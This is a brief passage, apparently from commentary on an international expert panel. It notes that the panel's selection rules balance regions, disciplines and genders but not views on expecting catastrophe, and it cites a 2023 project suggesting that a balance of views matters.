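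Its breadth could make its conclusions more acceptable to countries that do not trust American or British institutions. But the selection rules require a balance of regions, disciplines and genders, and not of views on whether to expect a catastrophe. In the 2023 project, each group learned most from a change of mind among people it already trusted, which suggests that a balance of views matters.
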